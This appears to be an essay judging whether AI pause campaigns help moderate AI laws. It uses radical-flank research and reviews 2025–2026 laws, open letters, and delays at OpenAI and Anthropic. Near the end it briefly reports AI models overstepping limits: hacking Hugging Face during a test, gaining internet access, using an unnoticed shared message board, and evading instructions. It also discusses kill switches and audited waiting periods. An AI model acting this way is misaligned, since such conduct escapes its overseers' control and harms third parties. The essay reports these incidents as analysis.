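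Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, was nearly the reverse of PauseAI. Its members blocked motorways and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting, but their main demand was that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. The Labour Party came to support a ban on new oil and gas licences. Most research on radical flanks is about groups with radical tactics, so its results don't easily apply to a group that is radical only in its aims.

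### Money and political outcomes

Haines developed the idea by studying the American civil rights movement. To test the common belief that militant Black groups had provoked a white backlash that hurt moderate ones, he traced the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), the moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while the income of SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups, generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors had responded to the radicals by funding the moderates.

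The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46 percent of them. Donors also had other reasons to give in the 1960s, when television was showing police attacks on peaceful marchers. And the study measures funding, which a movement can receive without winning anything. Haines did argue that the crisis the radicals created also helped to produce the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, which met old demands of the moderates. According to Morgan, the radicals in this argument included the Black Panthers, but they formed in 1966, too late to have influenced those laws.

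Studies that compare many movements have found less evidence of an effect. In Gamson's sample of 53 American groups, less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group worked for the same interests. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Of the 48 that had an armed group fighting alongside them, 46 percent succeeded, compared with 60 percent of the other 58, a gap that could be due to chance. Campaigns with an armed flank also drew about 50,000 people at their peak, against about 100,000 for the rest, although small campaigns may be more likely to produce armed offshoots.

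These campaigns have little in common with a dispute over AI rules. All of them had radical aims, so comparing them can't show what effect radical aims have. The comparison also counts limited successes as failures, so it leaves out the moderate gains that matter here.

Chenoweth and Schock cite case studies in which moderates benefited from radicals. Deana Rohlinger's research on the American anti-abortion movement found that moderate organisations could benefit from the more extreme rhetoric of others but had to distance themselves when the extremists turned violent. In a study of the Texas women's movement, moderates gained access to politicians by publicly separating themselves from radicals. In both cases the benefit depended partly on what the moderates did. But researchers tend to write case studies about movements in which something interesting happened, so these examples can't show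 how often radicals help.

### Experiments on support for moderate groups

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested aims and tactics separately. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 Americans in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Each participant read about two groups. The first had either moderate aims or radical ones, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year. It also used either peaceful tactics or radical ones, such as pouring blood over meat trucks or throwing stones at oil workers' cars. The second group had moderate aims and tactics, and its description was the same for everyone. The table shows average support for this second group.

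| What the first group was like | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment, a small effect. Radical aims had no detectable effect on that support. PauseAI most resembles the group in the second row, which has radical aims and peaceful tactics. In both experiments, support for the moderate group was slightly higher in that row than in the first, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

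In the animal rights experiment, radical aims cut support for the group that held them from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. The same may not be true of an AI pause, which about two thirds of Americans support in several polls. If most people don't see PauseAI's demand as extreme, moderate groups can't gain much by contrast with it. The contrast would matter more among legislators and officials, who may see a halt as far more radical than voters do, but nobody has run the experiment on them.

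The design also favoured a positive result, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. In real life, months may pass between the two, and people may remember only that climate activists throw things. Anchoring would have worked in the opposite direction, because someone who had just given the radicals a low score would have tended to give the moderates a similar one. The two mechanisms therefore can't simply be added together.

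Later experiments have given mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, used fake newspaper articles about a British dispute over university catering and an American campaign against fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British study, but only lowered support for the radicals in the American one. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which disruption put people off the activists but did not reduce support for the wider climate movement.

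### Just Stop Oil's motorway protests

The best-known test outside a laboratory is *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after, and the share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

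That rise of 2.6 points is not the flank effect, because a United Nations climate summit was in the news during the same fortnight. The better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also warmed more to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, found that each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average, so even if the link is causal, the protests added about:

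0.21 × 0.09 = 0.02 points

Average support rose by 0.06 points, so the protests would explain about a third of the increase, or a little under 1 of the 2.6 percentage points. The measure of awareness is also not very reliable, because around 60 percent of people said they had heard of a fictional organisation that the researchers had included as a check.

Awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to greater support for climate policies, or to more willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. A moderate group may therefore become slightly more popular without getting closer to the law it wants.

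A newer trial gives a more favourable result on policy. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt compared 2,573 people who had read one of a hundred real news articles about disruptive protests with 649 who had read none. In the preliminary results, support for three environmental policies was 3 percent higher among readers, from a baseline of 47 percent. Readers were also more likely to name the environment as a top national problem, but 5 percent less likely to call themselves environmentalists. Support for policies and concern about the environment as a national problem are closer to what a moderate campaign needs than warmer feelings towards Friends of the Earth, though nobody knows how long the effect of one article lasts.

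### When opponents treat everyone as one movement

Simpson and colleagues warn that a positive effect could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals belong together. British Conservatives tried this in 2023, when the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" and cited the group when justifying new oil and gas licences. During the same few months, public opinion moved from narrowly favouring a ban on new licences to opposing one.

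Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, doubt that the protesters caused the change in opinion. Conservative voters accounted for most of it, and government arguments about energy security are a more likely explanation. In a survey of 250 people, only 17 could say roughly what Just Stop Oil was demanding. By February 2025 opinion had returned to about where it started, and Labour had won a general election in the meantime. The label was easy to apply, but there is little sign that it did lasting damage.

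Just Stop Oil was a convenient target because most people disliked it, and only 16 percent viewed it favourably. Opponents of AI regulation would find it harder to discredit a moderate bill by linking it to a pause if most voters like the idea of a pause. They might do better by claiming that its supporters would give China the lead in AI.

### The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 is the closest thing to a natural test of this question in AI. It called for laboratories to pause, for governments to impose a moratorium if they refused, and for milder measures, including audits, liability for harm and new regulators. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and Elon Musk. No laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company within four months.

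The best evidence that the letter helped advance moderate rules comes from Brussels. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They thought parts of the letter alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised to write rules for the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and the final Act contains such rules. This fits the pattern of a flank effect, in which politicians reject a radical demand and present a milder one as the sensible response. However, European governments had already proposed provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, so the letter may have added urgency to rules that were coming anyway.

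The American senator Richard Blumenthal responded in a similar way. At a hearing on AI that he chaired that May, he dismissed the idea of a halt, arguing that rivals abroad would not stop, but he wanted safeguards. In September he and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced models, but Congress did not enact the proposal. Both senators could have wanted licensing without having heard of the letter, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had recommended it at the May hearing.

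The letter also put off some potential allies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose research the letter had cited, accused it of stoking fear about imaginary future systems and ignoring the harm companies were already doing. They also wanted regulation, particularly more transparency about how companies build their models. Some people who work on AI safety have come to regard the letter as a false alarm, because there was no disaster during the six months or from the models that followed. That is weak evidence against a warning about later systems, but a legislator who remembers the letter may still discount the next warning.

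### Whether asking for a pause spends political capital

Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". A forum post, *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, shares only the political objection. The political objection is that advocates have limited credibility and goodwill, and demanding a pause uses up a lot of both on something they are unlikely to get. An adviser who has called for a halt may not get a meeting about a reporting law. If she does, opponents can quote her as evidence that the law is only the first step.

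Some researchers would accept a pause later but oppose asking for one now. They fear that governments will agree to only one pause, and that an early one would come before AI is dangerous enough for the delay to matter most. Supporters reply that people warm to an idea as it becomes familiar, so a campaign that wants a pause in three years has to start asking now. They add that if everyone who favours a pause keeps quiet, milder proposals become the most extreme ones in the debate. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that people ask for a pause because they think the moderate alternatives are inadequate. That is a good reason to ask for one, but it doesn't answer a claim about how asking affects everyone else.

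The two sides are partly describing effects on different groups. A flank effect requires separate groups that the public can tell apart, which is why Moyer's scheme gives rebels and reformers different roles. The loss of credibility falls mainly on whoever makes the demand. PauseAI could therefore help Encode by asking for a halt, even though Encode would hurt itself if it made the same demand. PauseAI UK is in a harder position because it campaigns for both a pause and a liability law under one name, so ministers who dislike the pause may oppose the law too.

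Opponents don't need a pause campaign to call moderates extreme. SB 1047 would not have required a pause, and its critics still said it could send software developers to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their work. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* notes that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, have all argued that regulation in general could make America lose its lead. Some opponents do blur the distinction between moderates and pause campaigns. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, for example, attacks a pause as the proposal of "the AI safety movement" in general. If opponents would have used the same attack anyway, the pause campaigns have harmed moderates less than the objection assumes.

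American politicians are clearly willing to voice a wider range of demands about AI than they were in 2023. The proposal that year for a six-month pause came from outside Congress. By 2026, members had introduced bills to stop the building of data centres and to ban superintelligence. The heads of several AI companies had also called for a slowdown that year, which makes the idea harder to dismiss as fringe. But AI also became far more powerful over those three years, which alone could have changed what politicians were willing to say.

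There is very little direct evidence on whether pause campaigns help or harm moderate AI laws. No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing a demand for a pause changes support for a milder rule. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did the least to make them willing to act. This result is relevant to how a campaign should recruit, but the trial didn't measure effects on more moderate campaigns. The AI Policy Institute found that voters choose compulsory standards over every alternative, but nobody randomly varied whether those voters had first heard the case for a halt, so this finding doesn't answer the question either.

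Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could show half the participants a short news report about a PauseAI march, show the rest a report about something unrelated, and then ask everyone about a law like SB 53. They would need about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found for radical tactics. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many people. Running the experiment with legislative staff would be more informative, but they would be much harder to recruit.

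### What a campaign would have to show

A group that never wins its own demand can claim any moderate gain as its indirect effect. When Just Stop Oil announced the end of its disruptive protests in March 2025, it said it had achieved its demand because the Labour government had adopted a ban on new oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues found that coverage of licensing rose and fell with coverage of the protests, so the group probably helped make licences a political issue. But they conclude that it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without Just Stop Oil.

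Even if the flank effect is real, a campaign earns only part of the credit for any particular law. Suppose that a reporting law would have a 30 percent chance of passing without PauseAI, and that PauseAI's demand for a halt raises this to 35 percent. If the law then passes, the chance that PauseAI made the difference is 5 ÷ 35, or one in seven. PauseAI could fairly say that it had helped, but not count the law among its achievements, particularly if it also counted every other law that passed.

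To claim an indirect effect, a campaign should be able to produce at least some of the following:

- a prediction, written beforehand, of which moderate measure its demand would help and how
- drafts, minutes or interviews in which decision-makers say they chose the milder measure because of the pressure for a stronger one
- more or stronger moderate laws in places where the campaign was active than in similar places where it wasn't
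- testimony from moderate groups, which have little reason to flatter a rival, that the demand opened doors for them.

Critics who say that a pause campaign has damaged moderate work have to meet the same standard. They would need to find a legislator who was ready to vote for a reporting law and changed sides because of the campaign. It is easy to find an opponent who called the law a secret plan to stop AI, but that person may have opposed it anyway.

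## Whether laws and company slowdowns short of a pause count as gains

In the fifteen months to early December 2026, California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted part of their training. Frontier development continued throughout, so no pause campaign got the halt it wants. The table shows how far each measure fell short of a halt and what public evidence links it to a pause campaign.

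| Measure | Who acted | Does it bind? | How long does it last? | How far short of a pause | Evidence of pause campaigns' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, September 2025 | California | Yes | No end date | Companies publish safety plans and report incidents; the state can't stop training | Weak: Encode, a co-sponsor, is not a pause campaign |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) and signatories | No | Open-ended demand | Asks for a ban but stops nothing | Direct: a pause campaign wrote it |
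| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | New York | Yes, from January 2027 | No end date | Similar to SB 53 | Weak, for the same reason |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | AI company employees | No | Not applicable | Asks for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown | None beyond a shared concern |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | Only if it passes | Not in force | Closest to a pause in content | Its aim resembles FLI's |
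| OpenAI's first pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | No | Two weeks | Some reinforcement learning at one company | None; it followed a security breach |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | No | 11 days | The most capable models at one company | None; OpenAI gives an incident as the reason |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | No | At least six weeks | One training run; research continues | Weak: protest and criticism in the same month |

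### Laws, bills and a letter

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them to punish employees who raise concerns about such risks. New York's law is similar, but the version its legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to something a pause campaign would want. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's, which has no such bar.

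There are signs that rules like these can expand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) notes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for models it sells. He now wants Congress to require them for training runs and for models that companies use only internally. An incrementalist could argue that the state laws led to this broader proposal. But Anthropic supported such rules before any state had passed one, so its new position doesn't show that the state laws changed anyone's mind.

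More than 100,000 people signed FLI's October 2025 statement, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement wasn't binding, but it helps a campaign by showing how many kinds of people support the demand and by giving legislators something to copy. Eleven months later Sanders and Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that they took the idea from FLI.

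Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build more capable AI, which then builds its own successor.

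Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories of the July letter worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". DW11 (2026), in a series of forum posts titled *DW11's Shortform*, noted that no chief executive had signed, but OpenAI's chief scientist and several Anthropic co-founders had.

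How much the employees were asking for is debatable. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already make its companies pace development "with essentially no further preparation". If so, a request for tools could become a reason to wait. An international slowdown is harder, because each side has to check that the other is complying. For this reason, MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, makes verification central to its design. A treaty would therefore need some of the tools the employees want.

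The letter may already have led to a more specific proposal. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published years of data on the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a newly trained model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and that none cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own data. He also warned that a limit on loss would not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

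### Movement in the other direction

An amendment to the European Union's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of these duties had been due to start in August 2026.

The direct loss to a pause campaign is small, because these duties cover uses of AI such as screening job applicants, not the training of frontier models. But the postponement shows the risk of laws that take effect years after they pass. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Most of the postponed duties start at the end of that year or later, so if the forecast is right, such AI will probably arrive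 before they do.

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that in September Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. Yet Amodei's November essay credits the White House with steps towards an incident hotline with China, and with an accord that recommends independent evaluators inside AI companies. PauseAI US, which wants a treaty, could count the hotline as a very early form of the cooperation a treaty would require, although the hotline doesn't limit what either country builds.

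### How a six-week delay can become three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from his essay in which he says the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anyone who stole the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

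Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back relative to its rivals, while Lifland is estimating how much extra time the world gets.

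The main reason for the gap is that the delay stops one training run but leaves research going.

1. For six weeks, researchers continue to run experiments with the models they already have.
2. They find better training methods, which they can use in January. The new model therefore starts late but also starts from a better recipe. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this stored-up progress an "algorithmic overhang".
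3. What Anthropic loses is mostly the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks in which they don't have it.

A simple formula, much cruder than the project's own model, shows how this works. Let *s* be the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. Then:

days of delay = 42 × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

If the new model would make research 6 percent faster, *s* is 1.06 and the delay is 2.4 days. If it would make research 50 percent faster, the delay is 14 days. If Anthropic had stopped all its research as well, the delay would be the full 42 days. In this sketch, an estimate of two to three days means the new model speeds up research by about 5 to 8 percent.

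That could be too low. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping. If so, a new generation of models may well add more than a few percent. But if OpenAI or Google would reach dangerous capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic might not change when those capabilities arrive.

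The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If engineers use the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing the model, that benefit won't appear in a count of days. The company says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is moving more than a hundred others from the teams that build its models. These moves should slow research somewhat, and one commenter on StanislavKrym's post objected that calling the announcement just a delay overlooked them.

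### Why the shorter wait may matter more

Anthropic's other promise, which attracted less attention, was to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones.

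| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

A 14-day wait can cause a delay of more than 14 days because it applies again to every new model. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits, though, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström's figure of 84 days assumed six waits with no progress during any of them, and the model's figure is less than half that.

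By these estimates, the 14-day wait would gain roughly ten times as much time as the six-week delay. A campaign that scored announcements by the number of weeks they promised would wrongly rank the six-week delay higher. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, while the estimates are based on it continuing throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption.

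Neither wait meets the standard Amodei set in September. Gould and Bostock quote him arguing that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A wait of 126 days is about a third of a year, and 37 days is about a tenth.

Lifland's estimates and Gould and Bostock's come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The project's forecasts also change quickly. In August its most bullish forecaster gave a 50 percent chance that AI would match the best AI researchers before 2029, and by November the whole group thought 2027 likely. Estimates of a delay are probably more reliable than forecasts of a date, because they come from comparing two runs of one model, which cancels some of its errors.

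### What the delay could be worth as a precedent

If the safety problem could take up to thirty years to solve, with every length equally likely, a delay of two and a half days adds about 0.02 percentage points to the chance of solving it in time. If the delay also set a precedent that raised or lowered the chance of a full halt by 0.1 percentage points, that would matter more than four times as much. So whether the delay counts as a gain depends almost entirely on whether it makes other companies and governments more or less likely to slow down.

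Amodei expects companies to copy one another's good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in it. He gives no names or numbers, but one public sequence of events fits his theory. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and by his account the White House accord then recommended similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's promise may not have been the reason for that recommendation.

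Kaplan's data release is another case of one company following another. However, he was replying to OpenAI, so the release shows that companies will match each other's openness but not whether they will match a delay.

The 14-day wait could also show legislators whether such a rule is practical, and Lifland values it partly as practice. Nobody outside Anthropic can currently enforce it. To make a wait binding, annawang suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, with penalties for developers who wrongly claim that a model is too weak for the rule to cover.

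It is somewhat encouraging that slowing down did not visibly frighten shareholders. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. But rumours that the company had found new ways to break encryption had spread that weekend and might also have affected the price. Investors may also have agreed with Lifland that six weeks would change very little.

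A precedent can also set a low standard. Mowshowitz, responding to the essay, points out that a company trying to lead on safety by leading on capabilities encourages its rivals to race on both. If other companies learn from Anthropic that a responsible developer delays one run by six weeks and resumes when it decides it is ready, a government that later asks for a year will look extreme.

The precedent argument will be easier to judge after January. It would gain support if Anthropic extended the delay because it had missed its own safety standard, if a rival postponed a run and gave Anthropic's decision as a reason, or if a legislature wrote a waiting period into law.

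### How supporters of a pause judged the slowdowns

Lifland, who wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while America seeks a deal with China, called Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". He supports its proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He also agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous training, because he trusts companies to weigh the risks of their own work even less than he trusts the government to do so.

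Häggström is much harsher. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. After reading the November essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He thinks the only sensible response is to stop the car.

His image rests on the threshold argument's assumption that any speed above zero ends at the same cliff. But a driver who needed another hour to build an instrument that could find the edge would gain a lot from slowing down. Lifland accepts part of this reasoning, but he thinks the instrument is many years away, so he wants both the small measures and the pause.

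The main campaigns' demands are stricter tests than either verdict. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Anthropic's delay restricts neither, since the January run can be as large as planned. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, while Amodei still hopes to build very powerful AI safely. PauseAI's demand is the most similar in form to Anthropic's delay, because both make development wait until developers meet a safety condition. But PauseAI wants a worldwide pause under democratic control, while Anthropic will decide for itself when it has met its own condition.

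### Co-optation and regulatory capture

Since the dispute over scaling policies in 2023, critics have accused Anthropic of using the language of safety to make continued development look acceptable, a practice often called co-optation. They could say that November's announcement did this by applying the movement's central idea to something tiny. Fortune wrote in the headline of Nolan's article that Anthropic "hits pause". Someone who read only the headline could think that a leading developer had started to do what PauseAI asks, although Amodei wrote in the same essay that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

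If the charge is right, politicians and activists will ask for less once a company has made such a gesture. So far there is little sign of that. After Amodei's first call for a slowdown, on 12 September, lawmakers demanded more, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut in November, more than a hundred protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. But these people were already paying attention, and nobody has measured how the announcements affected the wider public.

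The protesters in San Francisco asked for a ban on recursive self-improvement, Casar has made the same ban a priority, and Amodei wants a "speed limit" on it. They may be converging on a measure that can pass, or advocates may be reducing their demand for a pause to what companies will discuss. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce their full bill alongside the narrower one, the first explanation will seem more likely.

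David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, makes the opposite complaint. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. Large companies usually do this by supporting requirements that they can easily afford and small competitors can't. Anthropic could certainly afford them. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record.

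The plan's contents give the charge mixed support. A waiting period sets back the companies with the best models most, because they gain most from using them in research. Amodei also says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies that obey safety rules should still be open to lawsuits. A company trying to escape regulation probably wouldn't ask for these things. But a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would have overridden some state laws, and would have required the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. After safety advocates objected, the company said that the bill's wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

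That small episode is stronger evidence that advocacy caused a change than anything in the first table, because advocates criticised a specific clause and the company promised to change it soon afterwards. But the credit belongs to safety advocates in general rather than to the pause campaigns in particular.

Sacks thinks the rules would burden Anthropic's competitors too much, while the co-optation critics think they would burden Anthropic too little. Both could be right about the same law, because rules can be expensive enough to discourage a start-up and still too weak to stop a company worth hundreds of billions. A pause campaign need not mind if fewer companies build frontier AI, but it should object if stronger rules are blocked in exchange.

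### Gamson's scheme and the three views

Gamson judged finished campaigns and set a high bar for success, so fitting these measures into his scheme is provisional and generous. The company slowdowns are closest to what he called pre-emption, in which a group makes gains without being recognized. OpenAI and Anthropic did a little of what the campaigns ask for but did not accept PauseAI or ControlAI as a party to the decision. Gamson used "co-optation" for recognition without gains, which is almost the reverse of what critics mean when they apply the word here.

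| Item | Nearest outcome in Gamson's scheme | If only the whole goal counts | If partial measures are steps | If organised capacity is the achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | None: it is the movement's own act | The right demand, but no gain | Helps to set the agenda | A gain in visible support |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Pre-emption, at most | No gain | A gain: state offices and a base for stronger laws | A gain for Encode's coalition |
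| Employee letter | None: the signatories speak for themselves | No gain, since it asks for no halt | A gain if governments build the tools | A gain in allies inside companies, if they stay active |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Some recognition of the demand, no gains yet | The right kind of law, if it passes | An agenda gain | A gain if it recruits supporters |
| OpenAI's two pauses | Pre-emption | No gain | A small gain, mostly from the controls that followed | No gain |
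| Anthropic's delay | Pre-emption | No gain, or a loss if it reassures people | A tiny direct gain plus an uncertain precedent | No gain unless campaigners use it to recruit |
| EU postponement | The loss of an earlier gain | Nearly irrelevant | A setback | No change |

OpenAI's second pause lasted only 11 days, but the company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. MIRI has asked for a similar "off-switch" that governments could use, whereas OpenAI controls this one. Still, a regulator that later wanted the power to stop a training run would be less likely to believe that doing so was impractical.

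### Whether incidents explain the change better than advocacy

Campaigners had been asking AI companies to slow down since 2023 without success. Then, within about five months in 2026, OpenAI paused twice, Anthropic postponed a run, and several chief executives called for slower development. The campaigns' steady growth over those three years does not explain such a sudden change well.

In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber abilities. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the investigation also found that OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and nobody had noticed. He says many people became far more alarmed as they learned the details.

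An evaluator could explain both of OpenAI's pauses without mentioning a campaign. OpenAI announced the first, which covered some of its reinforcement learning, on 18 August, within weeks of the breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The second has an even clearer cause, since OpenAI says a research model had gained limited internet access.

The employees' letter is harder to explain this way. News of the breach came out around the time the letter appeared, but collecting 1,134 signatures takes a while, so the organisers had probably started earlier. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the case for preparing to slow down was sound before anyone knew about the Hugging Face breach. The breach probably helped the letter get attention more than it prompted people to write it.

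Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. His first reason, given in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He published the essay a few days after Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Leaders rarely credit their critics, so his account doesn't rule out an effect from Coxon or the protests. Ortutay's report mentions both possible influences but gives more weight to events. Watchdogs had urged a slowdown for years, and the pressure rose in recent months as models appeared to evade human instructions.

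Anthropic had planned to start the run in November, and the protest at its headquarters took place on the 19th. If the company decided on the delay before then, that protest can't have caused it, although earlier criticism might have.

Incidents better explain when the companies acted than what they did. A company whose models have escaped their limits can fix the fault and carry on at full speed, as software companies usually do after a breach. In 2026, some people inside the companies also concluded that development itself should slow down, as campaigners had argued since 2023. Three years of advocacy may have made a slowdown seem a natural response. Researchers could test this by asking a sample of the 1,134 signatories when they first came to favour slowing down, and who or what persuaded them. If most named the breach or their own work with the models, the campaigns could claim little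 credit for the letter. If many named FLI's letters, a PauseAI march or a colleague who had joined one, the campaigns would have their first good evidence of influence inside the companies.
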